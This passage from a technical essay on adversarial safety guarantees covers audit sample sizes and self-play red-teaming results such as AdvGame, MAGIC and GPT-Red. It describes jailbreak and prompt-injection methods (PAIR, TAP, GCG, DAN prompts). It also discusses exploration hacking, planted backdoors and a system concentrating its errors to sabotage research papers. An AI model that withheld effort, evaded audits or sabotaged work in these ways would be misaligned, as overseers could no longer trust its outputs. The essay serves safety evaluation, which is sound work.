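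The company wants these checks for 50 groups: all flagged responses together, 30 topics and 19 languages. That makes 5,050 tests. It also wants to do about as well as five older rule-based filters that choose among the same three actions. Noarov and Roth's weighting is 1 where such a filter would show a response, 0 where it would order a review and −0.2 where it would block the response. Two tests per filter, one for the responses it shows and one for those it blocks, cover this weighting for any costs of this form, which brings the class to 5,060 tests.

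Each test needs about ten gates, plus a call to an older filter or to the program that identifies the topic or language. With ε = 0.01 and a starting estimate of 50% for every response, the correction algorithm makes fewer than 2,500 corrections. Each correction moves some estimates by exactly one percentage point, so all estimates remain whole percentages. The finished monitor would need on the order of 100,000 gates, not counting the calls.

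Ignoring constants, at a rate of $\ln T/\varepsilon^2$, 5,060 tests require about 85,000 labelled responses. The rate comes from Noarov and Roth's method, which builds its predictor differently from the correction algorithm, so a company using that algorithm might need more. The table shows how the requirement changes with the class.

| Class | Tests | Labelled responses |
|---|---|---|
| One business's three actions, without groups | 3 | 11,000 |
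| Thresholds in 50 groups, plus five older filters | 5,060 | 85,000 |
| Full multicalibration for the 50 groups | about $10^{32}$ | 740,000 |
| All circuits of 100 gates that read 100 bits | about $10^{508}$ | 12 million |

Suppose the business in the example shows 60% of the flagged responses. Their actual harm rate can exceed the monitor's average estimate by at most 0.01/0.6, or about 1.7 percentage points. None of their estimates is above 5%, so at most 6.7% of the responses shown are harmful.

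The guarantee relative to the five older filters is weaker. Following the monitor costs this business at most 2.6ε, or 0.026 per response, more than following the best of them. This bound adds up the errors in the relevant tests, counting blocked responses a fifth as much as shown ones. A possible loss of 0.026 is substantial, since sending every response to a reviewer costs only 0.05. Reducing ε to 0.002 would lower the bound to about 0.005 but require about 2.1 million labels.

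The claim does not cover harmful responses the filter misses or harm the experts do not recognise. It also treats each response separately, so a user could assemble a dangerous plan from several harmless-looking answers. If attackers write prompts to exploit the monitor's errors, the input distribution changes. The company could prepare for some changes by adding the corresponding reweighting functions to the class.

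The guarantee gives small groups little protection even though the class includes them. If one topic makes up 5% of flagged responses and the business shows 60% of those, the harm rate among the responses shown could be 33 percentage points higher than estimated. Adding all 570 combinations of a topic and a language would raise the number of labels only to about 110,000, but most combinations would be so rare that the company would learn almost nothing about them from an estimate with an error of 0.01. A topic such as biological weapons, where a single failure could matter, needs its own sample and its own ε.

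### How a class ages

A claim against a fixed class remains true as long as the system and its input distribution stay the same, but the class covers fewer of the real attackers as they become more capable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some measure of their progress. It tracks time horizons, which are the lengths of tasks, in skilled human working time, that models complete with a 50% success rate. On METR's largely software-based tasks, time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

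Suppose a developer's class includes circuits up to eight times the size of the strongest attack expected today. If attack power grew as fast as time horizons, this margin would disappear after three doublings, or about 11 months. A thousandfold margin would last about three years.

Margins of this kind require many more labelled examples. For circuits that read 100 bits, raising the limit from 100 gates to 800 increases the number needed at ε = 0.01 from about 12 million to 118 million.

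The comparison is loose because a time horizon measures human working time, not computation. A model with twice the horizon might find attacks that need no more gates than before, or discover a trick that makes the size limit irrelevant. Attackers can also retry, so a success rate of one half is not the right threshold for them. Cheaper computing would help them even if models stopped improving.

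Attacker tiers also become outdated, even though their definitions stay the same. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. The lowest tier is one person with limited expertise working for several days. According to METR, public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An amateur with such a model may therefore be able to do work that used to require a higher-tier attacker.

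The other kinds of class become outdated for different reasons. A class based on a decision does so when the available actions or their costs change, regardless of how capable attackers are. A class of circuits that call a particular model does so when attackers get a better model, possibly on the day a competitor releases it. A developer can plan for this by attaching an expiry condition to the claim, such as the release of any public model that outperforms those the circuits may call.

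## Checking the claim on a trained system

A reviewer judging a safety claim can ask four questions, in this order. Did the developer write down the class of adversaries? Do the test data match the stated distribution? Did someone independent of training search the class? Does the report give the remaining advantage with a confidence interval? A poor answer to one question weakens the answers to all the later ones.

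### The class and the data

The adversary class should be defined precisely enough that two people can agree on whether a given attack belongs to it. "Realistic attackers" is too vague, but "programs that may query the model 100 times and then send one English prompt of up to 500 words" comes close. The reviewer should also ask when the developer wrote the definition, because a developer who already knows which attacks succeed can exclude them, making the claim true but useless.

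A confidence interval describes only the distribution that the samples came from. If the claim concerns customers' prompts, a benchmark of harmful requests cannot confirm it. An auditor can look for a mismatch by training a classifier to distinguish the audit prompts from a fresh sample from the stated distribution. The samples also have to be independent. Ten rewrites of each of 320 requests give a much less precise estimate than 3,200 separate requests, because rewrites of the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

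### Auditing as a search

An auditor can measure the advantage of any given test by taking enough samples. The claim is that no test in the class has an advantage above ε, so the auditor has to look for the test with the largest advantage. Finding one above ε refutes the claim, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it unless the auditor has ruled out every test in the class.

If the class contains only a few tests, the auditor can try them all. If it is larger, the auditor trains a classifier or an attacker on part of the data to search for the best test, then measures that test on the rest. The correction algorithm for predictors has to do the same search, which can be intractable even with plenty of data.

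Suppose the claimed limit is 0.01 and the best test the auditor finds has an advantage of 0.002. The largest advantage in the class is then probably at least about 0.002, but it could be far above 0.01. A failed search shows only that this auditor, with this method and budget, found no test that exceeds the limit. If the trainer planted a cryptographic backdoor, every efficient auditor without the key would fail to find it.

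The attacker from the training game makes a poor auditor, because the defender has already learned to resist it and the attacker will probably miss the same weaknesses it missed in training. Evaluators can measure an auditor's skill by giving it systems with planted weaknesses. An auditor that finds 19 out of 20 is more convincing than one that finds five, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

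### How many samples an audit needs

Suppose the auditor chooses one test $D$ before seeing any data, then collects $n$ independent pairs, each with one output from the system and one from the reference. For each pair, let $Z_i = D(S_i) - D(R_i)$, which is −1, 0 or 1. The average $\bar{Z}$ estimates the advantage, up to its sign. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities, gives

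$$\Pr\big[\,|\bar{Z} - \mathbb{E}Z| \ge t\,\big] \le 2e^{-nt^2/2}.$$

To confirm an advantage below 0.01, the measured advantage plus the margin of error $t$ must stay below 0.01. A reasonable choice is $t = 0.005$, so that the system passes if its measured advantage is below 0.005. For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, which requires

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2/0.05)}{0.005^2} \approx 295{,}000 \text{ pairs.}$$

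With this many pairs, a system that exactly matches the reference passes at least 95% of the time. A margin of 0.01 would need only about 74,000 pairs, but then even a measured advantage of 0.001 would leave the result inconclusive.

For a million tests, the auditor can divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among them:

$$n = \frac{2\ln(2 \times 10^{6}/0.05)}{0.005^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ million pairs.}$$

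Every test can use the same pairs, so a million tests need less than five times as much data as one. The auditor must fix the list of tests in advance and run all of them. For the earlier class of about $10^{508}$ circuits, the formula gives about 94 million pairs. A large company might be able to collect that many, but nobody could run all the circuits.

An auditor who finds a promising test by searching the data cannot use the same data to confirm the test's advantage, because the search tends to select tests that look good by chance. Measuring that advantage takes another 295,000 pairs, and the result applies only to that test.

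Much smaller samples are enough when the reference never triggers the test, for example when the reference refuses every request and the test detects harm. If the true harm rate were 1% or more, the chance of no detections in 299 responses would be less than 5%. For a million such tests, 1,673 responses are enough if no test detects anything in any of them.

### AdvGame's experiments

Published experiments on attacker–defender training report attack success rates, the percentage of harmful requests for which a particular attack obtains a harmful answer. They do not report the largest advantage achieved by any adversary in a class. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the attackers in the evaluation were stronger than the training adversary.

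*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* includes a theorem that AdvGame has a unique equilibrium. The paper trained two defenders, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, each against an attacker of similar size, and used a larger model to judge the results. Training stopped after 1,000 steps or 48 hours on 16 GPUs, whichever came first. The baselines included the original models and versions trained with Self-RedTeam.

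The first evaluation used fixed prompts. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, combined with ready-made jailbreaks, the attack success rate fell from 31.6% to 4.7% for Qwen and from 25.0% to 7.4% for Llama. On DAN, a set of "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts, Llama's rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, while Self-RedTeam reached 32.3%.

The second evaluation used attacks that adapt to the model. PAIR and TAP use a language model to repeatedly rewrite a request based on the target's replies. GCG uses the target's weights to search for a string, often unreadable, that makes the target comply. The last column gives the results for AdvGame's own attacker with ten attempts per request.

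| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

GCG had more access than the training adversary and could use strings that the game ruled out. It still succeeded on about a quarter of requests, and on Qwen, AdvGame did slightly worse against it than Self-RedTeam did. PAIR and TAP, unlike the training adversary, could revise their prompts after each reply. But they did worse than the training adversary against the original Qwen and better against the original Llama, so they were not clearly stronger overall. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of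 resistance to readable attacks of roughly the training adversary's strength.

The table has no confidence intervals. HarmBench's test set has 320 requests, so 7.2% means 23 successes, and a 95% interval runs from about 5% to 11%. Even for a single attacker, a test of this size is much too small to establish an advantage below 0.01.

Llama complied with 69.9% of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.8%, and a claim about harm alone would not cover this drop. Rewards from the training setup also can't replace a separate audit. When the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing two, the rewards on validation data looked better for both players, but the attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.1% instead of 4.7%.

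### Other self-play results from 2026

Wen and colleagues proved that MAGIC's defender gives only safe responses at equilibrium. Their trained Qwen2.5-7B did much better than the original on fixed prompts, but stronger attacks still often succeeded. AutoDAN-turbo, an automated attack that adapts to its target, succeeded on 54.7% of requests, down from 75.0% before training. X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation, succeeded with at least one of ten strategies on 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

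Wen and colleagues also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, and concluded that the game had gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium. If the defender had reached the equilibrium in the theorem, AutoDAN-turbo could have succeeded only where its judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with the reward model used in training. AutoDAN-turbo's success rate of more than one half makes it more likely that the defender had only stopped losing to the attacker it was trained against. The multi-turn result is less direct evidence, since the theorem concerns replies to single prompts.

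In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained the same Qwen model against attackers with 7 and 14 billion parameters. On fixed adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, the attack success rate fell from 85.9% to 31.7% with the smaller attacker and to 21.2% with the larger one, so the stronger training adversary produced a better defender. But fixed prompts cannot adapt, so in that respect they are a weaker test than the training adversary. The researchers had also trained a multi-turn attacker that got harmful answers from GPT-4.1 on about 90% of test requests, but their main defender results do not include it. Their attackers settled on a few ways of framing requests, which the researchers think may explain why DAN prompts still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

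The results of training depended partly on chance. Over three runs of the full method, the success rate on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. When the attacker had no training before the game began, the average was 32.1% and the standard deviation was 16.9 points. An audit of one training run may therefore not apply to another run of the same method.

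Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The original Qwen model's success rate on WildJailbreak was 69.6% in AdvGame's evaluation and 85.9% in Bullwinkel and colleagues' evaluation, which used a different judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues took AdvGame's results from its paper, so their comparison of the two methods may partly reflect the difference between the judges.

The largest experiment is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which trained an attacker of the same name against many defenders at once, with about as much computing power as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, which means putting instructions meant to hijack an AI agent into text the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks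 against GPT-5.1 than the human participants had.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against the new model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition. On other attacks and tasks kept out of training, its defense success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

Many of the evaluation scenarios were new, but the main attacker was the same unusually strong adversary that had helped train the defender. The human attacks reused prompts written for earlier models, without adapting them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues note that people might find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try. The results show great progress against the training adversary, but the evaluation did not include a stronger one.

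Defences that stop most fixed attacks have failed much more often in studies where the attacker could adapt to them. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a failure rate of about one in three, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports rates of up to one in two.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Resolution's founders acknowledge that a safe equilibrium does not help if training ends somewhere else. They hope that learning theory and game theory together can predict which equilibria training will reach.

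An AdvGame experiment shows how much the training method matters. In the standard version, both players generate their training examples with a moving average of their recent weights. When they used their current weights instead, the success rate of attacks on Qwen rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. Both runs had the same game and theoretical equilibrium, so at least one must have ended far from equilibrium.

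In prover-estimator debate, the reward curve alone can be misleading. A good estimator keeps a dishonest prover's reward near zero. In Guan and Hou's experiments with models of three and eight billion parameters, the prover's average reward also stayed near zero, but because neither player had learned much.

Guan and Hou think the problems made each other worse. Incoherent sub-claims led to unreliable verdicts, which gave the estimator poor training data and the prover a weak signal. They recommend measuring the judge's reliability first, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and then training both players together. Experiments on this scale are already demanding for a small team. The eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 iterations.

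An auditor can test how far a trained system is from equilibrium by freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker earns 0.2 more than the old one, then α, the most that a player could gain by switching strategies, is at least 0.2. If it earns no more, α may still be large, because the new attacker may have missed the same weaknesses as the old one.

### The guarantee inside a safety case

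A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at UK AISI, outlines one for a system that is trained with debate and does AI research inside the company that built it. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The argument for this second copy rests on four claims.

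| Claim | Proposed support | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | A proof that suitable players of limited size exist, and signs that further training brings little improvement | Whether ordinary training can find that equilibrium, and whether models hold back |
| At any such equilibrium, the error rate is at most ε | A theorem about the debate protocol | Stability of the arguments, and systematic human error |
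| The error rate stays below ε during deployment | Continued training on the system's actual work | Whether updates are frequent enough |
| That error rate cannot lead to unacceptable outcomes | Limits on what the system can do, and an analysis of possible attacks | How many bad actions serious harm would take |

A guarantee against a class of tests belongs in the second row. In prover-estimator debate, it limits what a dishonest prover can earn, which is one step towards a limit on the error rate. The guarantee provides no evidence for the other three claims.

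Exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers during training, would undermine the first claim, because rewards could level off well short of the equilibrium. UK AISI suggests training the estimator further while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that the players were not holding back. It also suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and estimating how much reward better exploration would bring. UK AISI does not yet know how to turn any of its ideas into a reliable guarantee.

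The second claim depends on human judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias they share will not. Developers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers in a field such as mathematics, but the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. UK AISI leaves open how small the bias would have to be. A model would imitate the human judges during training, so developers would also need evidence that it does not deliberately misrepresent them.

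The fourth claim shows why an average error rate may not be enough. Suppose each run in the data centre involves 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1%, and sabotaging a research paper takes 50 bad actions. A run then contains ten errors on average. UK AISI assumes the worst case, in which the system places its errors where they do the most damage. The system could make 50 errors in one run out of five and none in the others, which still averages 1%, whereas 50 errors in one run would be almost impossible if errors were independent. In general, if a run has $N$ actions and the average error rate is $\varepsilon$, up to a fraction $N\varepsilon/Z$ of runs can contain $Z$ or more errors, which is 20% here.

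Resetting the data centre does not prevent this, because the system could decide whether to misbehave based on the task it receives. A stronger claim would treat each whole run as one sample and limit how often a run contains 50 or more bad actions, but it would still require a test that can recognise bad actions. As a separate check, the developers in the sketch train a version of the model to look for errors in the finished paper. They hold several debates and use the paper only if it passes all of them.

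The argument works only where a few mistakes can do little damage. If a single action could be catastrophic, the fourth claim fails, and retraining after a mistake comes too late to support the third. The developers would then need evidence that the system behaves well outside training as well as during it. UK AISI considers the argument too weak to rely on with current techniques, even for the limited use it describes.
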